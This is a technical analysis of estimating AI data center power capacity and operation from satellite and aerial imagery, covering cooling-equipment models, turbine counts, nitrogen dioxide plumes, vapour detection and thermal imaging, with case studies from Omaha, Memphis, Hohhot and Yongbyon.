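Cooling equipment has to remove the servers' heat, so its size limits how much power the servers can use for long. Epoch AI uses this limit to estimate a data center's capacity. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, its researchers worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on features visible in a sharp image: the number of fans, their diameter, and the unit's floor area. They built one model for air-cooled chillers, which relies on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers.

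The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Ordinary PUE is based on average energy use over a period and tends to be a little lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all others. A site with 100 MW of IT power would therefore have a total capacity of 120 or 140 MW, depending on which value is used.

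### The Omaha calculation

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a Google building in Omaha that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It reports an output of 210.5 MW of cooling and says this almost exactly matches a permit, which gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

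144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree, but the flow in the permit covers two buildings. NDEE lists 14 towers, seven per building. Each tower has two cells, with a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. One building therefore has half the total flow and about 106 MW of cooling.

Most likely the model's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings, and the caption gives the wrong number of towers. Epoch AI's own entry for the site lists 79 MW of IT power per building, which would make little sense if each had 210 MW of cooling. The capacity of the backup generators also suggests that the figure covers both buildings. At full load, the two buildings' 81 large generators, 67 main ones and 14 of a smaller type, burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW and, at a typical efficiency of 38%, could produce around 225 MW of electricity. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each and a peak PUE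 of 1.2 need 190 MW, which leaves some generators to spare, but they would need far more if each had 210 MW of cooling.

The 106 MW of cooling is 1.34 times the 79 MW of IT power, a larger difference than lighting and power supplies can explain. Part of the reason may be that a cooling-tower ton is a quarter larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, to allow for the heat that a chiller's compressor adds. Without that allowance, 106 MW becomes 85 MW, and the ratio falls to a more plausible 1.07.

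The permit is also a limited check on capacity in megawatts. It confirms how many towers Google installed and how much water they circulate, but not how much heat they remove. Converting flow to heat relies on a rule of thumb that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cools by 15, the same flow carries away 50% more heat.

Permits also describe plans that may never happen, so an image is better evidence of what stood at the site on a given date. The 2023 construction permit allowed 136 main generators and 40 of the smaller type, but the later operating permit covers only the 67 main and 14 smaller generators that Google had installed. In July 2026 the state proposed to allow 24 more cooling towers and 76 more generators, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's public notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had found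 the land for the fourth and fifth buildings still empty.

### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the equipment's operating conditions. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. In two cases they obtained the true cooling capacity, and they call their estimates for those near-perfect.

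The comparison range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before they did. The most useful figure for an inspector is their broader estimate that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the imagined site with 130 MW of IT power, that gives a range of 93 to 182 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lies outside it. If an agreement required states to declare every site above 100 MW, an estimate of 110 MW would prove very little. An estimate of 140 MW would give roughly 90% confidence that the site was over the limit, if errors in both directions are equally likely.

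For a site in Memphis, a capacity estimate from imagery can be compared with the owner's own figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to support 200 MW. The owner later stated in a stock-market filing that the first group of chips there had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the AI servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which makes 239 MW. The chiller estimate is 5% below the owner's figure and 16% below Epoch AI's adjusted figure.

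Even a rough estimate can refute a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt. Even if the true capacity were twice the estimate, it would be only 700 MW.

The range of 1.4 applies only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's researchers mistook the fans for cooling towers, and the model gave 1,500 MW. They rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water. Epoch AI now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the first result.

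The mistaken figure is close to the result of treating dry fans as evaporative ones. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, that cool a closed loop of water. The Omaha fans are nearly as wide but cool by evaporation, and each removes about 7.5 MW. Scaling that up for the larger fans and multiplying by 172 gives about 1.6 GW. A dry fan of the same size removes far less heat, because evaporating water carries away much more than blowing dry air over metal fins. The two kinds look alike from directly above. The researchers noticed the mistake because the answer was absurd, and they might well have accepted one that was only 50% too high.

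### Estimates from chips and power equipment

The best protection against such mistakes is a second estimate that does not depend on the fans. When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip and then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. It trusts this method more than the cooling model but can rarely use it, because the chips are indoors and companies seldom publish the numbers.

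Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, based on company reports, the chips, the cooling equipment and other sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, which fairly reflects the uncertainty at a site that companies discuss openly. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that six of the buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered. That is 103 MW each, the same IT power per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. The companies' figures agree, but this does not amount to an independent measurement.

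Analysts can also estimate capacity from substations. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists used an image on which the local utility had labelled an existing substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW in July 2024. A third substation later appeared at about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it too could supply about 150 MW. The utility's statement of May 2025 supports this, since it gave 142 MW for the second substation and said that another 150 MW would follow in the autumn. The method worked well here only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next door.

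However, the site's load can exceed what its substations supply. Together they supply 300 MW, while Epoch AI estimates the IT power alone at 340 MW. Cleanview also counts about 198 MW of gas turbines on the site, which brings the total supply to roughly 500 MW. At Abilene, the first substation can carry 200 MW, but two buildings at 147 MW each need 294 MW, so the rest would have to come from the on-site power plant. Estimating a site's maximum load from its power equipment therefore requires adding up every source, including any that reach the site underground.

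Estimates of computing power are much less stable than estimates of electrical power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated computing power of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000, but lowered the estimate of its electrical power only from 199 to 197 MW.

### Buildings with no visible fans

Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. It has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it, so an analyst has to estimate its capacity from generators, substations and permits. The generators are easy to see, and the Federation of American Scientists uses Amazon's Mississippi site as its example of backup units in neat rows.

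Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. That may be right for companies choosing the cheapest design, but a government that wanted to defeat this method could accept a higher cost. Amazon has shown that large AI buildings can work without an obvious row of fans.

### What a ceiling can settle

Capacity changes over time, so the inspector needs an image from the months in question. At Colossus, xAI began replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers in September 2025. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW during the work and raised it again in November. By February 2026 all the chillers were disconnected or gone, so counting the equipment then would have revealed little about the site's capacity the previous summer.

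The upper limit is also slightly uncertain. It could be higher, because cooling equipment generally removes more heat on a cool April day than in July, and an operator can bring in mobile units for a few months. It could also be lower, because some of the installed units may be spares that never run with the rest.

A ceiling in megawatts is an even looser limit on AI training. Epoch AI gives the first three Omaha buildings 79 MW of IT power each, but because it assumes newer chips in the later buildings, its totals imply computing power equal to 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100s respectively.

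A ceiling is therefore most useful for clearing an operator. Suppose the informant's site has an estimated cooling capacity of only 10 MW. With 10,000 H100s, it could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations from March to May, a tenth of the alleged run. Even if the true capacity were double the estimate and the chips did twice as much work per watt, the total would be only 1.2 × 10^26, less than half of the alleged run.

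If the images show cooling towers and 169 MW of capacity in place by February, the site could have done what the informant says. The images do not establish how much power the site drew.

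## Signs of operation in ordinary satellite photographs

Cooling towers look much the same from above whether the servers they cool are busy or switched off. A sharp optical image can still show that some equipment was running when the satellite passed, by capturing moving fans or the visible cloud that warm, wet air can form. A nearly idle site can produce the same signs, so an analyst has to consider other explanations for each one.

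### Turning fans

Many imaging satellites record blue, green and red light with separate rows of detectors, which sweep over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. Software then combines the recordings. A parked truck looks normal because it is in the same place in all of them. A turning fan blade moves between recordings, so its blue, green and red copies do not overlap, and coloured fringes appear on the fan.

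If a fan 5.5 metres across, the size of those at Google's Omaha site, turns twice a second and the satellite records red a tenth of a second after blue, the blade turns 72 degrees between the two recordings and its tip travels about 3.5 metres. That is easily enough to separate the colours, but satellites usually record colour in larger pixels than they use for fine detail, so the analyst sees coloured smudges rather than distinct blades. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are only about a metre wide, so they may show no colour fringes even at full speed.

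Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these fringes to estimate when buildings opened at a Huawei campus in Hohhot, in northern China. It lists the first building as operational from 11 June 2025 because the structure was complete and some cooling-tower fans showed coloured fringes. It cites the same two signs for Building 5 in an image from 18 August 2026. On that evidence, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the campus's IT power from 87 to 170 MW.

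The fringes are good evidence that some fans at Building 5 were turning on 18 August, but not that the building was drawing 83 MW, its estimated capacity. The building was still slightly unfinished on 12 May, and at another building on the campus Epoch AI allows three months after completion for installing the servers. By that rule, Building 5 would have opened in mid-August at the earliest, so the fans might have been turning for final tests. Many racks may also be empty. Epoch AI scales down its chip estimates at Horinger because companies reportedly fill only about 76% of the racks in the district.

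Fringes do not reveal a fan's speed either, partly because the blades look alike. If the fan in the example has eight blades, they stand 45 degrees apart, and a turn of 72 degrees looks the same as one of 27 or 117 degrees. The same fringes would therefore fit a fan turning at 45, 120 or 195 revolutions per minute. At 75 revolutions per minute, each blade would land where the next one had been, and the fan would look still.

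An analyst cannot determine a data center's load by counting the turning fans. A fan's airflow rises in proportion to its speed, but its power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the electricity. An operator with variable-speed fans therefore has good reason to run all of them slowly when the load is low. At a nearly idle site, fans may also turn because engineers are testing them, because a few servers still need cooling, or because wind is moving the blades of fans that are switched off.

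The Federation of American Scientists' guide does not discuss fringes. It describes optical images as better suited to showing construction than operation, and suggests that vehicles might be the only sign of activity at a finished site. Horinger shows that this is too pessimistic, but the guide's general preference is still sound, because a new roof remains visible in later images, while a fan may stop a minute after the image is taken. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, makes a similar point about a US intelligence research programme that detects human activity in satellite images. Activity is continuous, but the images are sparse and irregular. The programme chose heavy construction as its first test.

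### Vapour above cooling towers

The white cloud above a cooling tower consists of droplets, which form only if the outgoing air cools enough for some of its invisible water vapour to condense. At 25°C, a kilogram of saturated air from a tower carries about 20 grams of vapour. If it mixes with a kilogram of outside air at 0°C that carries 3 grams, the mixture has about 11.5 grams per kilogram at 12.5°C, a temperature at which air can hold only 9. The surplus condenses into a cloud. On a 32°C afternoon at 30% humidity, the mixture stays far below saturation, so no cloud appears even at full server load.

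Missing vapour is therefore evidence of inactivity only if the weather would have made vapour visible. Researchers at Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions partly from satellite images, faced the same problem at coal plants. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, they discarded images of smokestack vapour if the air was at 32°C or above, at 24°C or above with humidity of 36% or less, or at 14°C or above with humidity of 26% or less. An inspector could apply similar cut-offs using weather records for the hour of the image, though these would rule out most summer afternoons in Texas or the Emirates.

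An image of Horinger from 5 March 2026, a time of year when vapour condenses easily, shows vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, where the towers were newly installed and a crane was still overhead. Epoch AI concluded that Building 1 was probably still running and that Building 4 was not yet at full capacity. The comparison is useful because both buildings had the same weather. It would be weaker if they used different cooling equipment, since dry coolers never produce a cloud and some wet towers heat the outgoing air to prevent one.

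On a cold, damp morning, a cooling tower carrying a tenth of its normal heat can produce a visible cloud, so vapour alone is not enough to distinguish a nearly idle site from a busy one. Researchers have tried to estimate heat from the cloud's volume, which is far more demanding than detecting a cloud.

### Snow, open water, lights and vehicles

Other signs are weaker, mostly because they have so many ordinary causes.

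| Sign | Why it may mean operation | What could produce it at a nearly idle site |
|---|---|---|
| Snow missing from cooling equipment or a roof | Waste heat melted it | Sunshine, wind, office heating, workers with shovels |
| Open water in ice near a discharge pipe | Warm water keeps ice from forming | A fast current, a storm drain, a neighbouring factory |
| Lights at night | People are working there | Security lamps, construction at night |
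| Parked vehicles | Staff are inside | Guards, builders, technicians fitting servers |

Unlike fans and vapour, snow can record several days of heat. If snow fell on Monday and an image from Thursday shows a bare cooling yard among white car parks, the equipment was probably warm for part of that time. Snow on a roof doesn't show that the data hall below was idle, because a busy hall's roof can stay covered if it is well insulated and the heat leaves through towers next to the building.

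Unfrozen water is most useful as a sign of operation at sites that draw cooling water from a river or lake and return it warm. At Yongbyon, for example, analysts look for it beside the reactors. A data center with cooling towers releases most of its heat into the air, so it may not discharge any warm water.

Night lights can mislead an analyst about whether activity at a site has risen or fallen. Data halls have few windows, and builders often work under floodlights, so a site may look darker once it opens. VIIRS night-light images also have pixels about 750 metres wide, which usually mix a data center's lights with those of its neighbours.

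Cars are a poor guide to load because a data center needs roughly as many guards and technicians at 20% load as at 90%. Cars can still support other evidence. Epoch AI mentions cars in front of Building 4 at Horinger in May 2026, but only alongside a finished structure and fringes on the fans. A full car park can also mean that builders are still at work. The Federation of American Scientists found signs of storage or construction next to the car park at xAI's Colossus in Memphis when the site was already running.

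### Turbines present and turbines running

The same site is the clearest example of the difference between equipment that is present and equipment that is running. xAI needed more electricity than the Memphis grid could initially supply, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines that it described as permanent, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). On 31 March, photographs taken from a plane hired on behalf of the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines on the site.

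The photographs established how many turbines there were but led to a dispute over how many were in use. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were active, according to *12th June 2025* (Willison, 2025), which summarized reporting by The Guardian. Ordinary photographs could not disprove this because a gas turbine's exhaust is mostly clear. At a later xAI site, Scientific American described the exhaust as a shimmer above the stacks.

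In April the law center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. The images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines, which contradicted the mayor's account, at least for the time of the flight. They could not show how much power each turbine was producing, because a turbine running at low output as a reserve also gives off hot exhaust, and one that has just stopped stays warm for a while.

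By 1 May, xAI was drawing grid power from the site's second substation. The Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the temporary turbines would be removed. According to the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), satellite images showed by mid-June that xAI had removed some smaller turbines but installed three larger ones. The county permitted 15 turbines in July, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

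The Federation of American Scientists took the October count of 12 turbines as a sign that xAI was keeping to its permit. That is reasonable, because a site with 12 turbines cannot be running more than the 15 allowed. An optical image can verify a limit on the amount of equipment, but it doesn't show whether any of it is on. The mayor's claim was about turbine use, and no satellite could have checked it well, because SatVu had no working satellite between December 2023 and March 2026. The thermal images came from planes and drones, and an inspector who arrives months later in another country is unlikely to find such images.

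xAI built a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center. In late January 2026, reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* and counted 27 turbines, 15 of them running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since at least November. An inspector could have reported 27, 18 or 15 turbines, depending on whether they were asked to count those installed, used over several months, or running at that moment.

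### Detecting turbines by their pollution

Satellites can also detect turbines through the nitrogen dioxide they emit. The gas absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, and instruments in orbit measure how much light has been absorbed. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, applied this method to the Southaven plant using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour of daylight. Its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so it cannot distinguish one turbine from another.

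Researchers compared April to July 2025, before the plant opened, with the same months of 2026, and found that the average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres had risen by 50%. An older power station nearby emitted too little to explain the rise, and the wind had weakened by only about 15%. To follow the plant over time, the researchers rotated the images so that the wind blew in the same direction in each, then averaged them over two-week periods to make the plume stand out.

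The first detected emissions, in December 2025, were 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. Both figures include a large correction because the method underestimated emissions by an average factor of 1.78 at seven power plants with stack monitors.

This record is valuable to an inspector working after the fact because it covers a whole year and nobody had to order the images in advance. But it has a high detection threshold, so a missing plume does not show that a gas plant was off. According to records Floodlight obtained, the plant was already running in November, a month before TEMPO detected it. With the pollution controls its permit requires, the full plant would emit only about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected.

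The plant's output in megawatts also can't be determined from its emissions. Gauld and colleagues calculated 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour for the turbines without controls by dividing the emissions by the turbines' full capacity. If the turbines ran at half power, the true figure would be twice as high, so using 0.93 to estimate load would assume that they ran at full power. That is unlikely, because the researchers found that emissions lagged behind the number of turbines installed. By August 2026 the plant had 69 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,771 MW, while the data center's computers needed nearly 1,000 MW.

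### What Climate TRACE learned from power plants

The largest test of whether archived images can show that a facility was operating used power plants, which report their output in many countries. WattTime and TransitionZero, two members of Climate TRACE, trained machine-learning models to detect vapour in images from PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. The vapour rises from natural-draft cooling towers, the tall curved kind, and from smokestacks with wet scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust.

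The training data consisted of images from 2015 to 2022 of 74 plants with cooling towers and 99 with scrubbers, in the United States, Europe and Australia, matched to the output each plant reported for about the same time. Discarding cloudy and faulty images left about 76,000 for the first group and 96,000 for the second, with some overlap. For each image, the models estimated whether the plant was on, meaning above 5% of capacity, and what share of its capacity it was using. Further models combined these estimates into an average for the past 30 days.

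The results for cooling towers are the most relevant to data centers:

| Task | Plants like those in training | Other plants | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off, one image (1 is perfect) | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Share of capacity, one image (typical error) | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Share of capacity, 30-day average (typical error) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

For the first two columns, the researchers tested the models only on plants held out of training. The on-or-off score is average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images of running plants above images of idle ones. The simple guess is "always on" in the first row and the average share of capacity in the other two.

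An error of 0.20 would be about 34 MW at the imagined 169 MW data center. If the model estimated that the site ran at 80% of capacity in April, the true figure could easily be 60% or close to 100%. Such estimates are good enough to tell a nearly idle month from a busy one, but they are poor evidence of high load. The models also tended to give middling estimates for plants running at high load, which is the case an inspector would most want to recognise.

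The errors were much larger at three plants with scrubbers in Türkiye, where estimates from single images were too low by 30 to 41 percentage points on average. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* mentions that some plants do not always run their scrubbers, in which case a busy plant produces no scrubber cloud. Cooling is a safer sign, because a plant cannot operate without it. All three satellite systems also pass in mid-morning, so the models had to estimate activity for the rest of the day from patterns at the training plants, most of them American or European. Those estimates would be wrong for a plant with a different daily routine.

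An outside check found the same contrast between good averages and poor individual estimates. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024) compared Climate TRACE's figures for American plants with those in a separate emissions database. For the 65 plants where Climate TRACE had used image-reading models, the average difference was −1.1%, but the standard deviation was 46%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so an inspector relying on the estimate for a single site could still be far off.

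For the other 1,726 plants, Climate TRACE had mostly assumed that each ran at the national average share of its capacity, and its figures were on average 50% lower than the database's. An inspector should be just as wary of estimating a data center's activity from its capacity and a typical rate of use.

The method might transfer to data centers, though probably with lower accuracy at first. The training plants had capacities of at least 500 MW, and a coal plant of that size sends roughly 600 MW of heat to its cooling towers, several times what the imagined data center produces. Most data centers with wet cooling use shorter, fan-driven towers, which produce smaller clouds. Climate TRACE has since extended its method to such towers at power plants, according to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025).

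The bigger obstacle is training data, since data centers rarely publish their hourly load. The parties to an AI agreement could remove this obstacle by sharing meter readings from some of their declared sites, which researchers could match to archived images. The researchers would also need many images. For one group of power plants, Climate TRACE's researchers had an average of 836 images per plant over four years, or about 51 every 90 days. PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 together can provide close to that number under average cloud, but Landsat alone would supply only five or six in 90 days.

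Sentinel-2 has no thermal camera, but some researchers have tried to detect heat in its images. In *Detection of changes in the heat emissions signature of buildings*, Suaza-Medina, Lacasta and colleagues (2025) trained models on the satellite's longest-wavelength band, at about 2.2 micrometres, and daily air temperature. Their best model classified farm buildings as active or inactive with an accuracy of 0.96. It probably did not detect warm roofs, because in daylight a surface at 30°C reflects thousands of times more sunlight at that wavelength than it emits as heat. The model may have relied on damp ground, seasonal farm routines or something else that changed when the buildings were in use. If it relied on seasonal routines, it would be useless for data centers, which work the same way all year.

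## Telling from thermal images whether a site was running

The cooling equipment of a running data center is warm and constantly gives off infrared radiation, so a thermal image can show activity that a photograph would miss unless it caught a turning fan or a cloud of vapour. But sunshine also warms roofs and asphalt, often by more than servers warm the cooling equipment, so the main difficulty is telling the two sources of heat apart.

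### From radiation to temperature

For a single patch of ground, the relationship between temperature and the radiation that a thermal camera measures is:

radiation at the satellite = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × radiation from the sky] + radiation from the air

B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter would give off at the surface's temperature, T. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of this that the real surface gives off: about 0.97 for grass, around 0.9 for many painted roofs, and below 0.3 for polished metal. Surfaces with low emissivity reflect more of the radiation that reaches them from the sky. The transmittance, τ, is the fraction of radiation from the surface that gets through the air, which also adds some of its own. An analyst looks up ε, uses weather data to estimate τ and the radiation from the air and sky, and solves for T.

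The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the Landsat archive, does this calculation for users. It takes humidity and air temperature from a weather model, and emissivity from a world map based on images from the ASTER instrument. According to USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Temperature data gaps due to missing ASTER GED*, those images date from 2000 to 2008. Most large AI data centers are newer, so the map gives the emissivity of whatever was on the site before they were built.

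If the emissivity map gives 0.97, the value for a field, but the new roof there has an emissivity of 0.90, the roof emits about 7% less radiation than the calculation assumes. At Landsat's wavelength, a 1% drop in radiation makes a surface appear about 0.7°C cooler. Reflected sky radiation offsets only part of the loss, so the roof would appear 3 or 4°C too cool, which could hide a running site. The error is nearly the same in every image of that roof, so it mostly cancels when an analyst compares one date with another.

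Errors caused by the atmosphere change from day to day, but they affect a data center and the warehouse next door almost equally, so they mostly cancel when the two are compared within one image. Thin cloud is an exception because it may cover the data center but not the warehouse. It is colder than the ground and makes whatever lies beneath it look cooler. USGS currently corrects for the atmosphere with one thermal channel. *Development of an Uncertainty Workflow* (2025) describes work towards a version that uses two.

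### Sun and time of day

*Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026), which uses ECOSTRESS images to check a model of local air temperature, notes that surface and air temperatures are closer at night and can differ greatly by day, especially over bare and built-up ground. Plants stay cooler because they evaporate water. In a Landsat image, usually taken at 10 a.m., even an empty building in a field may therefore stand out clearly as a warm rectangle.

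Surfaces heated by the sun cool slowly at night. Thick concrete can stay warm past midnight, so the last hours before dawn are the best time to look for waste heat. Landsat's rare night images may need extra work, because USGS's *Landsat 8-9 OLI/TIRS Collection 2 Level-2 Science Products* rules out surface temperatures for scenes that contain only thermal data. *Enhancements to the USGS Landsat Level 2 surface temperature and emissivity product* (2026) lists support for images taken in little or no sunlight among the planned improvements. For now, an analyst can still compare the raw radiation from neighbouring surfaces.

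SatVu's daytime images can also make a shiny roof look hotter than it is. HotSat-1, like HotSat-2, had a mid-wave infrared camera, according to ESA. At those wavelengths, roughly 3 to 5 micrometres, a shiny roof at noon can reflect about as much sunlight as it emits heat. Reflected sunlight is negligible at Landsat's wavelength of nearly 11 micrometres.

Cooling towers can look cold while they are running. On an afternoon at 32°C and 30% humidity, evaporation might cool the air leaving a tower to about 27°C, far cooler than a sunlit car park. An analyst searching only for hot spots would miss a busy site in Arizona in June. The same tower would probably stand out as warm on a winter night.

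### How pixels dilute heat

Each thermal pixel records one value for all the ground inside it. Suppose 500 square metres of cooling equipment are 15°C warmer than everything around them. A Landsat thermal pixel covers 100 × 100 = 10,000 square metres, so its average temperature rises by:

500 ÷ 10,000 × 15°C = 0.75°C

| Sensor | Pixel width | Area of one pixel | Rise caused by the warm equipment |
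|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat | 3.5 m | 12 m² | 15°C in pixels that lie wholly inside the patch |
| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 4,900 m² | 1.5°C |
| ASTER | 90 m | 8,100 m² | 0.9°C |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10,000 m² | 0.75°C |
| VIIRS | 375 m | About 141,000 m² | 0.05°C |

The coarser figures assume that all the equipment falls inside one pixel. If the equipment is centred on the corner where four Landsat pixels meet, each pixel warms by less than 0.2°C. Landsat's thermal files also come on a grid of 30-metre squares, which is finer than the sensor's resolution, so a cluster of eleven warm squares may be a single measurement.

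The cooling equipment would add 0.75°C, which Landsat's cameras can detect because their noise is around a tenth of a degree. But neighbouring surfaces differ by several degrees whether or not a site is running. If the morning sun makes the roof of the 200-by-100-metre data hall 10°C warmer than a nearby field, the two Landsat pixels it fills rise by 10°C, thirteen times as much as the cooling equipment would add. White roofs reduce this effect but do not remove it.

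A larger site is more likely to show up. A cooling yard of 100 by 30 metres, again 15°C warmer than its surroundings, would raise the temperature of a single Landsat pixel by up to 4.5°C. Fifteen degrees may be slightly too high, since Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air leaves the cooling equipment of Phoenix-area data centers 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air. However, the satellite mostly measures the metal of the fans and casings, which may be warmer or cooler than the air passing through them.

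### Comparing a site with its neighbours and its past

A single temperature means little on its own. Analysts can learn more by comparing the site with similar buildings in the same image, which removes most of the effect of that day's weather, and with its own earlier images, which removes most of the effect of its materials. Doing both gives:

change due to operation ≈ (site − control) during the period − (site − control) before it

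Suppose the December inspector's site was finished but not yet running in January, when its cooling yard measured 12°C and a nearby warehouse measured 11°C. In April the yard measured 27.5°C and the warehouse 24°C. The warehouse warmed by 13°C without any servers, so operation might explain only the remaining 2.5°C of the yard's 15.5°C rise.

If the "before" images show a field, the comparison measures the effect of building a data center, whether or not anyone ever switched it on. The most useful "before" images were taken after the equipment was complete but before the site started operating, a period of two to seven months at the AI sites whose dates Epoch AI estimated. Part of the 2.5°C in the example could come from the change of season, because the temperature gap between dark and pale roofs widens as the sun gets stronger. A careful analyst would therefore use several control buildings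 with different roofs, or compare April images from different years if the building was already standing.

More images make a temperature change easier to detect. Landsat provides about five images in 90 days. If the gap between the yard and the warehouse varies by about 1°C from one image to the next for reasons unconnected with servers, then with five images from before the period and five from during it, the uncertainty in the change is √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.6°C. The 0.75°C from the small patch of equipment would be only slightly larger than this uncertainty, while the 4.5°C from the large yard would be seven times larger.

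The steady day-long temperature that Scher and Thiergart suggested looking for seems less promising for satellites. Indoor temperatures may well be steady, but the roof warms and cools with the sun, and the cooling equipment's temperature changes with the outside air. A yard that is warmer than its neighbours both at noon and before dawn would be better evidence, and ECOSTRESS can sometimes provide images at both times.

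### The test at Yongbyon

The most detailed public test of archived thermal images comes from Yongbyon, where North Korea makes material for nuclear weapons. For *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, studied 29 sets of Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024. They converted the recorded radiation to surface temperatures, rescaled each image to compare different seasons, and looked for buildings whose temperatures stood out from the area's average.

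They then compared the results with what was known about two reactors that stand close together. The older, called the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, produces plutonium and gives off roughly 25 MW of heat. The newer is an experimental light-water reactor. CSIS assigns 19 of the 27 months to a category:

| Signal at the reactors | Reactor running | Reactor reported stopped |
|---|---|---|
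| Strong | 8 | 0 |
| Weak | 7 | 2 |
| None distinguishable | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 3 |

Some strong signals came from the river rather than the buildings. In December 2022 and December 2023, the water was warm at the reactors' discharge point and downstream of it. An Airbus image taken six days before the December 2023 observation shows water coming out of the older reactor's pipe, which supports the thermal evidence. But CSIS attributed a warm patch in the river just south of the reactors in January 2022 to rocks and sand that low water had exposed to the sun.

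The thermal images often missed activity. The reactors gave a strong signal in only 8 of the 16 months when at least one was known to be running. The true rate may be lower, because the study leaves another eight months unclassified, and none of them is on CSIS's full list of months with a strong signal. If a reactor was running in all eight, the rate falls to 8 in 24. CSIS thinks the most likely reason for the missed activity is that Landsat is not sensitive enough. A reactor may also have been running at low power, or have restarted too recently for the heat to build up.

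A weak signal did not help show whether the site was running, since it appeared in 7 of the 16 months when the site was running and 2 of the 3 when it was stopped. On 7 February 2023 there was no distinguishable signal, although an image from three days earlier had shown water coming out of the pipe.

### How little a zero proves

CSIS stresses that no strong signal appeared while the reactors were known to be stopped, so it considers it reasonable to infer from a strong signal alone that they are probably running. But only three images in the table fall in reported stoppages. They date from 11 November 2022, 27 September 2023 and a 17 April that CSIS places in both 2022 and 2023. The year must be 2023, because April 2022 is listed as a month with a strong signal.

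If a stopped reactor gave a strong signal with probability p, the chance of seeing none in three images would be (1 − p)³. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.63

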